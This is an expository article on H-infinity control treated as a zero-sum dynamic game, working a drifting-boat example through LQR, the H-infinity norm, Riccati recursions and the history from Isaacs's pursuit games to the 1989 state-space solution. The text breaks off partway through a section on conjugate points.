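# H-infinity control as a dynamic game, and robust adversarial reinforcement learning

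## What does it mean to design a controller for the worst case?

H-infinity control is a method for designing controllers, the devices or programs that steer a machine by measuring what it does and correcting it. An H-infinity controller keeps the harm a disturbance can do below a fixed multiple of the disturbance's size, whatever shape the disturbance takes. Older methods mostly assume random disturbances and minimise the average harm. Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard showed that engineers can find worst-case controllers by solving a game in which an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance to do as much harm as possible. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, later used such an opponent to train robots and other agents.

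In *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, Başar and Bernhard (2008) say that a central problem in control theory is to design a controller that performs acceptably for a family of plants under many kinds of disturbance, rather than for one plant with known inputs.

### Plants, feedback and disturbances

A plant is the system under control, such as an aircraft, a robot arm or a chemical reactor. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determine how it will evolve. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular speed. The controller acts on the plant through an input u, and any other input is a disturbance, w.

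Each detector at LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015, runs more than 300 controllers. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) redesigns one that keeps the suspended mirrors aligned. The plant is the mirrors and their suspensions, and ground motion is a disturbance. Sensor error is also a disturbance, because the controller moves the mirrors in response to false readings. A stronger correction reduces the effect of ground motion but injects more sensor noise.

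An open-loop controller applies a fixed sequence of inputs without observing the plant. A feedback, or closed-loop, controller computes each input from what it has just observed. A plant is stable if it stays near its target whenever it starts near it. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that stability often requires feedback.

Disturbances can come from errors in the model as well as from outside the system. Vernade and colleagues approximate each joint of a simulated running robot as a damped spring, and put every effect this model leaves out into a disturbance term. The model is useful while that term stays small. But this error depends on how the robot is moving, so there is little reason to expect it to behave like random noise, and that is a good part of the argument for worst-case design.

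### The linear-quadratic regulator

A boat that drifts near a mooring point makes a plant small enough to solve by hand. Let x(t) be its distance from the mooring at step t, u(t) the distance the engine moves it, and w(t) the distance the current moves it:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The designer wants the boat close to the mooring and the engine mostly idle, so the quadratic cost is x(t)² + u(t)², summed over all time steps. Squaring makes a two-metre error four times as bad as a one-metre error. The feedback law is u = −Kx, where the gain K sets how large a correction the engine makes in one step for a given error.

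The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises the average of such a cost when the plant is linear and the disturbance is random noise. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, defends it as the simplest non-trivial problem in optimal control. Many plants are close to linear over their operating range, partly because engineers work hard to build them that way, and the designer chooses the cost anyway.

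Suppose that w has mean zero and variance one, and that each step's noise is independent of everything before it. With the engine off, the variance of x grows by one at every step, and the cost grows without limit. With feedback, the boat follows x(t+1) = (1 − K)x(t) + w(t), and for any K between 0 and 2 its variance settles at 1/(K(2 − K)). The average cost per step is then (1 + K²)/(K(2 − K)). This is 2.14 for a gain of 0.3, which corrects too little, and 2.54 for a gain of 1.2, which corrects too much.

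The best gain lies between those two, and dynamic programming, which finds good decisions by first working out what each later state will cost, locates it. Write Px² for the extra cost of starting at x instead of at the mooring, and λ for the long-run average cost per step. If the controller acts optimally from now on, the two must satisfy

λ + Px² = min over u of [x² + u² + P·E(x + u + w)²]

where E stands for the average over the noise. Because w has mean zero and is independent of x and u, E(x + u + w)² equals (x + u)² + 1. The 1 does not depend on u. It contributes P to the average cost, so λ = P, and it drops out of the choice of input. Recht states the general version of this: noise raises the cost that the controller can achieve but does not change which action is best.

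What remains is to minimise x² + u² + P(x + u)². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Px/(1 + P), so K = P/(1 + P). Putting that input back into the equation leaves

P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² = P + 1

This is the Riccati equation, the quadratic equation whose solution gives the value function. (For plants with several state variables, P becomes a matrix, and software solves the same kind of equation.) The cost is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so P is the positive root, 1.618, the golden ratio. The gain is K = 0.618, and the average cost per step under unit-variance noise is λ = 1.618.

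The regulator also makes the boat stable, since each step shrinks the error to 0.382 of its former size. Vernade and colleagues point out more generally that, with no disturbance, the remaining cost falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. When the boat is one metre out, the remaining cost is 1.618. The first step incurs 1 + 0.382 of this, which leaves 0.236.

### The H-infinity norm

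The LQR calculation relies on random w. To drop that assumption, a designer needs a measure of harm that makes sense for every disturbance, and H-infinity control uses energy. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared size over time, or the integral in continuous time. Put the two quantities that the cost penalises into one output, z = (x, u); the energy of z is then the total cost. Start the boat at its mooring, so that all of the cost comes from the disturbance. The H-infinity norm of the controlled plant is the largest value that

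√(energy of z) / √(energy of w)

can approach, over all disturbances with finite, non-zero energy. The square of the norm is therefore the largest cost per unit of disturbance energy. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) uses the standard vocabulary: a designer sets a threshold γ, the attenuation level, and a controller attenuates the disturbance if it keeps the norm below γ.

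Searching through every possible disturbance looks hopeless, but for linear plants there is a shortcut. Feed a stable linear plant a sine wave, and after a while the output is a sine wave of the same frequency, magnified or shrunk. The frequency response records the magnification at each frequency, and the H-infinity norm is its peak. (With several inputs and outputs the magnification also depends on direction, and the norm takes the worst direction as well.)

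Frazzoli (2011) gives a short proof in *I/O Stability*. A signal's energy is the sum of its energies at the separate frequencies (Parseval's theorem). The plant multiplies the energy at each frequency by the square of the magnification there, so the output energy is at most the squared peak magnification times the input energy. A sine wave at the worst frequency comes arbitrarily close to this bound if it decays slowly enough. To compute the norm, an engineer guesses a value γ and builds a matrix from it and the plant's matrices. The norm is below γ exactly when that matrix has no purely imaginary eigenvalues, so the engineer can approximate the norm by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

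On the boat with K = 0.618, a steady current of one metre per step has frequency zero. The boat settles 1.618 metres from its mooring, where the engine cancels the current, and the cost is 1.618² + 1² = 3.618 per step. A current that alternates between +1 and −1 has the highest frequency in discrete time, and its cost is only 0.724 per step. Both currents have one unit of energy per step. The steady current is the worst case, so the H-infinity norm is √3.618, or about 1.90. A real disturbance of finite energy has to stop eventually, so a long steady push can get arbitrarily close to this value but never reach it.

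The average of the squared magnification over all frequencies is 1.618, which is again the LQR cost. Unit-variance white noise spreads its energy evenly over the frequencies, so the expected cost is this average, whereas the H-infinity norm is the maximum magnification at any frequency. The square root of the average is called the H2 norm. *Mixed H2/H-infinity Data-Driven Control Design for Hard Disk Drives* (2018) explains that it equals the standard deviation of the output under such noise.

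MacMillan and McCuller describe the H-infinity norm as robustness against an adversary that directs all the noise power to the worst frequency. They add that LIGO's surroundings are "plenty adversarial" without actively working against its controllers, which seems true of most plants. The worst case still matters because a plant that responds weakly to noise on average can respond strongly at one frequency. Frazzoli gives the example of a plant whose H2 norm approaches zero as its resonance narrows, while its H-infinity norm stays at one. The H-infinity norm also bears on errors in the model, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) uses it to measure robustness to dynamics that the model omits.

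Measuring signals by their energy does not suit every task. A designer who must keep a robot from hitting a wall cares more about the largest deviation than about a sum over time. *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (2025) covers two alternatives alongside the H-infinity norm, one that bounds the output's peak in terms of the disturbance's energy and one that bounds it in terms of the disturbance's peak.

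### Zero-sum games

Taking the maximum over all disturbances amounts to letting an opponent choose the disturbance. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose the controller can correct gently or firmly, and the disturbance player can push steadily or in alternation. The table shows the controller's cost for each pair of choices, using invented numbers.

| | Steady push | Alternating push |
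|---|---|---|
| Gentle correction | 5 | 1 |
| Firm correction | 3 | 2 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. The controller's best response to an alternating push is the gentle correction, at a cost of 1, and its best response to a steady push is the firm correction. The disturbance player's best response to either correction is the steady push.

Firm correction and steady push are best responses to each other, which makes them a saddle point, where neither player gains by deviating alone. Their cost of 3 is the highest in its row and the lowest in its column. (Sagnol and Borndörfer define the saddle point with highest and lowest exchanged, because their row player wants a large payoff.) By correcting firmly, the controller guarantees a cost of at most 3, and by pushing steadily, the disturbance player guarantees a cost of at least 3. But if the push alternates,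 firm correction results in a cost of 2, while gentle correction would have resulted in a cost of 1.

Some tables have no saddle point. If the bottom row were 2 and 3 instead, one of the players would rather switch at every pair of choices. With a fixed choice, the controller could only guarantee a result no higher than 3, and the disturbance player could only guarantee one no lower than 2. The players can close this gap by randomising. If the controller corrects gently one time in five, the result averages 2.6 against either push, and the disturbance player can secure the same average by pushing steadily two times in five. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum table has a solution of this kind, provided that the players may randomise. Without a saddle point, a player who must commit first to a fixed choice does worse, so the order of moves matters too. In this table,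 the result is 3 if the controller commits first and 2 if the disturbance player does.

### Policies, rewards and Markov games

Reinforcement learning describes control in different terms. A policy is a feedback law, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the agent maximises reward where a controller minimises cost. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The boat in random currents is an example, with state x, action u, reward −(x² + u²), and a random next state with mean x + u and variance one. Most reinforcement learning also shrinks later rewards by a discount factor β below one, though the boat's cost has no discount. Recht observes that discounting simplifies the equations of dynamic programming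 but adds another setting to tune.

The fields differ most in what the designer knows. The LQR calculation requires the plant's equation, while a reinforcement learning agent has to find a good policy from experience, without that equation.

A Markov game adds more agents, and all the agents' actions together determine the rewards and the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953, around the time other mathematicians introduced Markov decision processes, according to *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025). In a zero-sum Markov game, two agents act at the same time and one's reward is the other's loss. If the opponent has only one action, the game reduces to an ordinary decision process, as *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) notes. When the opponent has a choice of actions, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the altered table.

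Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such games are of interest even when an agent has no rival. The uncertainty the agent faces can be treated as a "fictitious opponent", and the equilibrium policy then has the best worst-case reward. An equilibrium always exists when the game has finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. That result doesn't cover the boat, which has a continuous range of positions and an undiscounted cost, so the existence of an equilibrium has to be proved separately.

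Suppose an opponent who can see x chooses the current to make the cost as high as possible. The LQR derivation then fails only at the line that replaces E(x + u + w)² with (x + u)² + 1, because w can now have the same sign as x + u every time. An opponent with unlimited strength could also drive the cost to infinity against any gain, so the game has to limit the energy of w or penalize it. With such a penalty, does the boat still have a best gain, and how far is it from 0.618?

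## How did pursuit games lead to H-infinity design?

In the early 1950s, mathematicians began to study opponents who act continuously on a moving machine, with enemy aircraft in mind. Control engineers arrived at the same equations in the late 1980s, after controllers that were optimal for their models had failed on plants that differed slightly from those models.

### Isaacs and the homicidal chauffeur

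Rufus Isaacs worked from 1948 to 1954 in the mathematics department of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then served the US Air Force. In an account quoted in MacTutor's biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, he describes how the RAND group compared ways to steer a missile towards an aircraft, and for each one someone could think of a manoeuvre that would make the missile miss. Isaacs concluded that finding the best pursuit required considering the best evasion too. This led to the theory of differential games, in which two players continuously influence a state that changes according to differential equations.

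Isaacs's first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), includes the homicidal chauffeur game, in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius R, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. The driver wins by getting within a distance ε of the pedestrian. LaValle (2020), in *Differential Game Theory*, compares the pedestrian to a bullfighter facing a charging bull.

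A pedestrian who steps aside at the last moment ends up inside the car's turning circle, and the driver has to pull away and come round again. Whether this trick works indefinitely depends on ε, R and the ratio ρ of the pedestrian's speed to the car's. The driver can force a capture from every starting position if

ε/R > √(1 − ρ²) + ρ·arcsin ρ − 1

For a pedestrian half as fast as the car, the right-hand side is 0.128. A car with a turning radius of six metres then needs a reach of about 0.77 metres, which is less than half the width of most cars. If the pedestrian moves at 80 percent of the car's speed, the required reach is 2.05 metres. If the car's reach is shorter than required, the winner depends on where the two start.

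Isaacs's colleagues were enthusiastic at first, then told him the work was "Too hard" or "Not rigorous". A journal rejected *Games of Pursuit*, and Isaacs found the rejection understandable, since the paper's treatment of continuous games was crude and contained errors. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, Isaacs published the theory only in internal RAND papers until 1965. His book *Differential Games* came out that year and won the Lanchester Prize of the Operations Research Society of America.

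### Pursuit with quadratic costs

Also in 1965, Ho, Bryson and Baron, in *Differential games and optimal pursuit-evasion strategies*, solved a class of pursuit problems with methods from the calculus of variations. Missile engineers already used a rule called proportional navigation, which turns the missile at a rate proportional to how fast its line of sight to the target rotates. Ho and his co-authors proved that the rule is an optimal intercept strategy. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, credits them with the first study of games that have linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

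A chase along a line shows how such a game behaves. Let x be the gap between the players, u the pursuer's velocity and v the evader's, so that the gap changes at the rate v − u. The pursuer minimises, and the evader maximises,

x(T)² + ∫(u² − cv²) dt

where T is the time at which the chase ends. The first term is the squared miss distance. The term −cv² charges the evader for effort at a price c, and it is the kind of penalty that the boat's opponent needs. If both play optimally with τ seconds left, the result is

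x² / (1 + (1 − 1/c)τ)

With c = 2, a gap of one metre ten seconds before the end gives the pursuer a cost of only 1/6. With c = 1/2, the denominator is 1 − τ, so the evader can make the cost arbitrarily large in any chase longer than one second, and the game has no solution.

The trouble comes from the term 1 − 1/c, in which the two players' contributions have opposite signs. The linear-quadratic regulator has only one player, so nothing is subtracted. A term that can take either sign is called indefinite, and indefinite terms came up again in H-infinity control.

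### Minimax control before H-infinity

Some control theorists saw that the evader could stand for a disturbance. Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings (2025), in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems*, trace the idea to work by Dorato and Drenick in the 1960s. Hans Witsenhausen in 1968, and Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes in the early 1970s, studied controllers for cases where the designer knows only that the disturbances lie in a given set. According to Başar and Bernhard, the name "minimax controller" came from the statistical decision theory of the 1950s. They say that the first attempts did not lead to a general design method because the theory of differential games was not yet developed enough, particularly on what each player knows and when. A designer has to address this because a feedback controller acts on measurements.

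Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, give the early work more credit. They call a 1967 paper by Medanic remarkably prescient for using linear-quadratic games to design controllers that tolerate uncertainty. By their account, Mageirou and Ho built on it in 1977 and arrived at what engineers later called the game-theory or Riccati approach to H-infinity control, which others rediscovered independently ten years later. Safonov took part in the events he describes, but if the dates are right, much of the mathematics was available before most control engineers had a use for it.

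According to Bernhard, Mageirou had also found that when the game goes on forever, a positive definite solution of the Riccati equation gives the correct value, but the evader's corresponding feedback law may not be an equilibrium strategy.

### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

The regulator in the boat example measures the state directly, but most controllers cannot. In the 1960s, the standard solution was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which gives the regulator an estimate of the state. A Kalman filter, the best estimator for linear plants with Gaussian noise, computes that estimate from noisy measurements.

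By 1975 LQG had run into difficulties. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. An LQG study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results. Safonov and Fan blame inadequate attention to stability margins, which measure how far a plant can depart from its model before the controlled system becomes unstable.

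A gain of 0.618 keeps the boat stable if the engine moves it m times as far as the controller commands, for any m between 0 and 3.24. The upper limit exists because the boat moves in discrete steps, so a large enough correction overshoots by more than the original error. P. K. Wong, a master's student at MIT, proved in 1975 that regulators that act in continuous time and measure the full state have no such upper limit. They also tolerate a reduction in gain of up to half, and both results hold even when the gains of several control inputs vary at once.

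Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, examined whether any such guarantee survives the addition of a Kalman filter. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let q be the weight on state errors, σ the intensity of the noise that drives the plant, and m the actuator's true strength divided by its modelled strength. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), stability requires both

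d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0

If q = σ = 60, then f = d = 10. The second condition fails if m exceeds 1.01, and the first fails if m is below 0.92. An actuator 2 percent stronger than the model assumes therefore makes this optimal design unstable. Raising q and σ further makes the margin arbitrarily small. Engineers had often raised these settings hoping to make a design less sensitive.

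Many LQG controllers have good margins, but Doyle pointed out that the method does not guarantee them, so the designer has to check each controller.

### Zames and the frequency domain

George Zames, of McGill University, wanted to make robustness part of the optimisation. In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, Zames (1981) observed that older frequency-response methods still dominated many areas of design despite the success of optimal control, and argued that the two solve different problems. Optimal control assumes a disturbance with one known spectrum, but in many applications the designer knows only a set of possible spectra. An audio engineer, for instance, may have to deal with a narrow-band signal that could lie anywhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz, rather than a single signal that covers the whole band.

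Zames therefore measured a system by its H-infinity norm, using weights to mark the frequencies where disturbances matter. The norm is named after H∞, one of the Hardy spaces, which are families of functions of a complex variable.

This norm is also useful when the model has errors. When two systems are connected in series, the norm of the combined system is at most the product of their norms, so a bound on an unknown part gives a bound on the whole. The quadratic norm used in optimal control is much harder to estimate for systems in series. Zames could therefore represent an uncertain plant as a ball of possible plants around a nominal one and look for feedback that shrinks the ball.

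Zames's formulation includes a worst case but no second player. The first solutions relied on complex analysis and operator theory and were laborious. The general procedure of 1984 required solving several Riccati equations of increasing size and tended to produce controllers with many more state variables than the plant.

### The 1989 solution

Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the work to two Riccati equations and a controller with as many state variables as the plant. The first equation covers the case in which the controller measures the whole state:

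AᵀX + XA − X(B₂B₂ᵀ − γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ)X + C₁ᵀC₁ = 0

Here X is the unknown, A describes how the plant evolves by itself, B₂ how the control enters, B₁ how the disturbance enters, and C₁ which deviations count as harm. The bracket subtracts the disturbance's contribution from the controller's, and is the matrix version of 1 − 1/c from the chase along a line. As γ grows, the disturbance's contribution vanishes and the equation becomes the regulator's. If γ is too small, the equation has no suitable solution and no controller can achieve that attenuation level. When measurements are incomplete, the second equation handles estimation, and the largest eigenvalue of the product of the two solutions must also be below γ².

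Doyle and colleagues recognised these as the Riccati equations of linear-quadratic differential games and found the analogy "intuitively appealing", though their proofs do not rely on it. They credit Khargonekar, Petersen, Rotea and Zhou with connecting H-infinity control to such games in earlier papers and showing that a constant gain suffices when the controller measures the state. They also mention Gilead Tadmor, who used the maximum principle, a standard tool of optimal control, to extend the results to plants that change over time and tasks of finite length.

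### What Başar and Bernhard added

Tamer Başar presented a derivation based directly on dynamic games at a control conference in Tampa in December 1989 and published the journal version in 1991. The derivation covers plants that evolve in discrete steps and uses dynamic programming to solve the game. Mannini and colleagues credit it with reconciling H-infinity control with the older theory of dynamic games.

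Limebeer, Green and Walker presented *Discrete time H∞ control* (1989) at the same conference as Başar. They used linear-quadratic games to describe every controller that meets a given bound, mainly for time-varying plants and finite durations. Ihnseok Rhee and Jason Speyer published another game-based solution for finite durations in 1991.

Başar and Bernhard's *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* (1991; second edition 1995) treats H-infinity control as itself a game, because keeping the largest possible ratio of harm to disturbance small is already a minimax problem. A frequency response describes a plant whose properties stay fixed, but the game formulation also covers problems that end after a set time, such as ten seconds, or in which the controller receives measurements late or only at intervals. The book works through these cases in both continuous and discrete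 time. The second edition added filtering, links to risk-sensitive control, and nonlinear plants, for which the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation replaces the Riccati equation.

Reviewers recommended the book as a text for advanced graduate courses and as a standard reference. Readers needed to know only basic linear control theory, because the authors developed the necessary game theory in the text.

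### From evader to guarantee

By the mid-1990s control engineers described the opponent quite differently from Isaacs. De Souza, Shaked and Fu (1995) write that the controller "plays against nature", which can pick the worst possible disturbance. An enemy pilot has aims and a limited aircraft, and in a pursuit game the price c can represent the real effort of a manoeuvre. In H-infinity control the designer sets the price, γ², according to the guarantee that the design should provide. Bernhard states the connection exactly. The norm can be at most γ if and only if the controller can keep

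∫(|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt

from exceeding zero against every disturbance w of finite energy, where z is the output that the design penalises. Rearranged, this says that the energy of the output is at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance.

The order of play changes too. Isaacs's driver and pedestrian act at the same time, each responding to the other's position, whereas Mannini and colleagues have the controller commit first and the disturbance player respond. A designer can accept the disadvantage of moving first because a bound that holds against a disturbance chosen with full knowledge of the controller also holds against one chosen without that knowledge.

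In the solution of Doyle and colleagues, the worst-case input is γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx when the controller measures the state x. If the plant starts at rest, both x and this input are zero. The disturbance player's best move is then to do nothing, because the energy penalty for any push would exceed the harm it caused. This result would be useless for predicting what an enemy pilot will do, but it gives the designer a guaranteed limit on the harm that any disturbance of a given energy can cause.

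## How is the game solved when the state can be measured?

When the current was random, the best gain for the boat was 0.618. Now an opponent that knows where the boat is chooses the current at every step. Suppose we give the opponent a fixed amount of energy, say one unit, and look for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost. This problem is awkward to solve step by step because the opponent's options depend on how much energy it has left, so the players would have to track the remaining energy as well as the boat.

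Başar and Bernhard's approach replaces the limit with a price. The disturbance player can use any amount of energy but pays γ² for each unit. The controller tries to minimise, and the disturbance player to maximise,

Σ [x(t)² + u(t)² − γ²w(t)²]

*On the Regret of H∞ Control* (Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros, 2022) calls this the soft-constrained version of the original problem. The payoff from each step now depends only on what happens in that step, so dynamic programming works as it did for the regulator. This assumes the controller measures the state exactly. Noisy measurements require a second Riccati equation, as in the 1989 solution.

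### One step of the game

Suppose the players have already worked out the rest of the game, and that it is worth M times the square of the boat's next position. In the current step they then compete over

x² + u² − γ²w² + M(x + u + w)²

Take the disturbance player's choice first. As a function of w, this expression is a parabola with leading coefficient M − γ². If M is larger than γ², the parabola opens upwards: a large enough push always adds more to the future cost than the disturbance player pays for it, and the payoff has no upper limit. If M is smaller than γ², the parabola has a peak at

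w = M(x + u)/(γ² − M)

With this push, the payoff becomes x² + u² + F(x + u)², where F = γ²M/(γ² − M). This is the expression the regulator minimised, with F in place of P. So the controller can account for the opponent by increasing the weight on future error from M to F. For example, if M = 1.5 and γ² = 3, the weight doubles to 3.

The controller's best input is u = −Fx/(1 + F), which gives a value of (1 + F/(1 + F))x². Since the payoff curves upwards in u and downwards in w, the two players' best choices form a saddle point, so the result is the same whichever player moves first.

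### The Riccati recursion

The value of one step becomes the M of the step before it. Writing F in terms of M gives the Riccati recursion

new M = 1 + M/(1 + (1 − 1/γ²)M)

The calculation starts at the end of the game, where M = 0 because there is no future cost. For γ² = 3, M is 1 with one step left, 1.6 with two, 1.774 with three and 1.813 with four, and it settles at 1.823. The gain at each step is M − 1, so the engine stays off in the last step, when a correction could no longer reduce the cost. With four steps left, the gain is already 0.813.

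In a game that goes on forever, M is the same at every step. The recursion then simplifies to

M² = M + γ²/(γ² − 1)

As γ grows, this approaches the regulator's equation, M² = M + 1.

For a plant with several state variables, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), and a cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu per step, Karapetyan and colleagues give the recursion as

Λ = I + (BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²I)M(t+1)

M(t) = Q + AᵀM(t+1)Λ⁻¹A

The bracket again subtracts the disturbance's contribution from the controller's. The two feedback laws are

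u = −R⁻¹BᵀM(t+1)Λ⁻¹Ax and w = γ⁻²M(t+1)Λ⁻¹Ax

and when both players use them, the next state is Λ⁻¹Ax. The condition that M be smaller than γ² now applies to every eigenvalue of M(t+1), at every step. If M exceeds γ² in even one direction, the disturbance player can push in that direction and raise the payoff without limit.

When the game has no end, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* that some controller keeps the payoff finite if and only if the stationary equation has a solution between zero and γ²I. Their game also includes ordinary random noise, which does not change the best gain for a given γ, just as it did not change the regulator's.

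### From the saddle point to a bound

If the controller uses its saddle-point strategy, no disturbance can produce a payoff above the value of the game. In symbols,

cost − γ² × (energy of w) ≤ Mx(0)²

If the boat starts at its mooring, then x(0) = 0 and the right-hand side is zero. The cost is therefore at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance, for every disturbance of finite energy. Taking square roots shows that the H-infinity norm is at most γ.

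If the boat starts away from its mooring and there is no current, the cost of bringing it back is positive while the energy of w is zero. The ratio of cost to energy then has no bound, though the inequality with Mx(0)² on the right still holds.

For the boat, the slack in the inequality has a simple form. With γ² = 3 and K = 0.823, completing the square at each step and adding up the steps gives

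cost = 1.823x(0)² + 3 × (energy of w) − 1.177 × Σ (w(t) − 0.274x(t))²

The disturbance player's best response is w = 0.274x, and the last term is what it loses by deviating from this. A steady current of one metre per step pushes the boat out to 1.215 metres. The last term is then 0.523 per step, which reduces the cost from 3 to 2.477 per step. The frequency response gives the same figure and shows that a steady current is the worst case for this gain. A disturbance would have to follow w = 0.274x exactly to bring the ratio up to 3. If the boat starts at the mooring, where x = 0, following this rule means the disturbance never pushes it.

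### Lowering the price

| γ² | Gain K | Disturbance player's best push | Highest actual cost per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent (LQR) | 0.618 | none | 3.62 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.145x | 2.90 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 0.274x | 2.48 |
| 2 | 1 | any | 2 |

Lowering the penalty γ² on disturbance energy makes the opponent more aggressive, and the controller responds with a higher gain. A design for γ² = 5 guarantees a cost of at most 5 per unit of disturbance energy, but it actually keeps the cost below 2.90. The gap between the guaranteed and actual bounds closes only at γ² = 2.

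At that price M is also 2, and the terms that contain w become

−2w² + 2(x + u + w)² = 2(x + u)² + 4(x + u)w

The w² terms have cancelled, so the disturbance player's problem is no longer strictly concave. The remaining expression is linear in w and rises without limit in one direction unless x + u = 0. The controller therefore has to choose u = −x, which is a gain of 1 and cancels the whole error in a single step. Each push w then moves the boat by w, and the engine moves it back by w in the next step, for a total cost of 2w². All disturbances are now equally harmful per unit of energy, so the disturbance player is indifferent among them.

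We can confirm from the frequency response that 1 is the best constant gain. The penalty per unit of energy exceeds 2 for the steady current if the gain is lower, and for the alternating current if it is higher.

When γ² is below 2, the recursion breaks down. For γ² = 1.9, M is 1 with one step left, 1.679 with two and 1.935 with three, which is more than 1.9. In any game of four steps or more, the disturbance player can therefore make the payoff as large as it likes. No controller can prevent this, even a nonlinear one or one with memory, because the recursion finds the best that any controller can do with what it has observed so far. The limit on γ² is lower for shorter games: 1 for two steps, 1.71 for three and 1.93 for four.

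The controller does this badly partly because it has to act before it can measure the current, w(t). If it could measure w(t) first, it could set u = −w, which would keep the boat at its mooring and halve the cost to w².

### Searching for the smallest γ

A short calculation gave the boat's limit of √2, but most plants have no such formula. Bernhard explains that minimising the norm directly is hard, but it is feasible to determine whether any controller can bring the norm down to a given γ. An engineer can therefore find the smallest feasible γ by repeatedly halving an interval, as when computing the norm of a given plant.

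The search works because a larger γ makes M smaller, so if one level is feasible, all higher levels are too. For the boat, γ = 1 is too low and γ = 2 is feasible. The midpoint, 1.5, gives M = 1.932, which is below γ² = 2.25, so 1.5 becomes the upper end. At 1.25, M is 2.240, which is above γ² = 1.563, so 1.25 becomes the lower end. In the next two tests, 1.375 is too low and 1.4375 is feasible. Ten tests in all locate √2 to within 0.001.

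Karapetyan and colleagues note that at the smallest feasible γ, the game that penalizes the disturbance has the same optimal controller as the original problem if the plant starts at rest. At a higher γ, the game's controller still meets its guarantee, but some other controller has a lower worst case.

### Starting away from the mooring

If the boat starts some distance out and the opponent can use only a fixed amount of energy, the appropriate penalty on that energy, set by γ, depends on the starting distance. Karapetyan and colleagues look for it by trial and error, adjusting γ until the worst disturbance uses exactly the energy allowed.

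Mannini and colleagues work through the boat's equations, which they take from an example in Başar and Bernhard's *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*. If the disturbance's energy is limited to one unit, the H-infinity gain of 1 is optimal when the boat starts within √3 (about 1.73) metres of its mooring. Farther out, the matching γ² rises and the best gain falls. The best gain is 0.823 for a start at 3.25 metres (γ² = 3) and 0.725 for a start at 6.26 metres (γ² = 5). At very large distances, one unit of energy hardly matters next to the initial error, and the best gain approaches the regulator's 0.618.

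The optimal correction is therefore not proportional to the error, even though the plant is linear. Most H-infinity designs still use one constant gain, which is easier to analyse and is exactly right for a plant that starts at rest.

### Continuous time

In continuous time the players choose u and w at every instant, and the Riccati equation is the one for measured states in the 1989 solution. With B and D for how the control and the disturbance enter the plant, and a general weight R on the control, it reads

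AᵀP + PA + Q − P(BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²DDᵀ)P = 0

The value of the infinite game is x(0)ᵀPx(0), and the feedback laws are u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx and w = γ⁻²DᵀPx. Wu, Zhu and Su (2026), in *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, point out that the equation for P can have several symmetric solutions. The relevant one keeps the plant stable when both players use their feedback laws.

If the boat moves continuously, with dx/dt = u + w, the equation is (1 − 1/γ²)P² = 1. The solution is the positive root, P = γ/√(γ² − 1), because the negative root would steer the boat away from its mooring. The gain K equals P. For γ² = 3 the gain is 1.22, compared with 1 for the regulator.

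The limit on γ is now 1 instead of √2, because the engine can respond to a push at once. No controller reaches this limit. The gain is 7.1 at γ = 1.01 and 22.4 at γ = 1.001, and it keeps growing as γ approaches 1. A real engine could not follow the commands such a high gain produces, so an engineer has to stop the search above the limit.

There is also no separate requirement that γ² exceed M. Over a short interval h, the disturbance player incurs a penalty of γ²w²h for applying a disturbance w, while the part of the future cost that grows with w² is proportional to h². The penalty is therefore larger when h is small enough. An infeasible γ causes a different problem.

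### Conjugate points

In a game of fixed length, the designer computes P backwards from the end, and P can become infinite before the calculation reaches the start. For the continuous boat with γ² = 1/2 and no penalty on the final state, P is the tangent of the time left, which becomes infinite 1.57 seconds before the end. A game shorter than 1.57 seconds has a solution for this γ, but in a longer one the disturbance player can make the payoff arbitrarily large.

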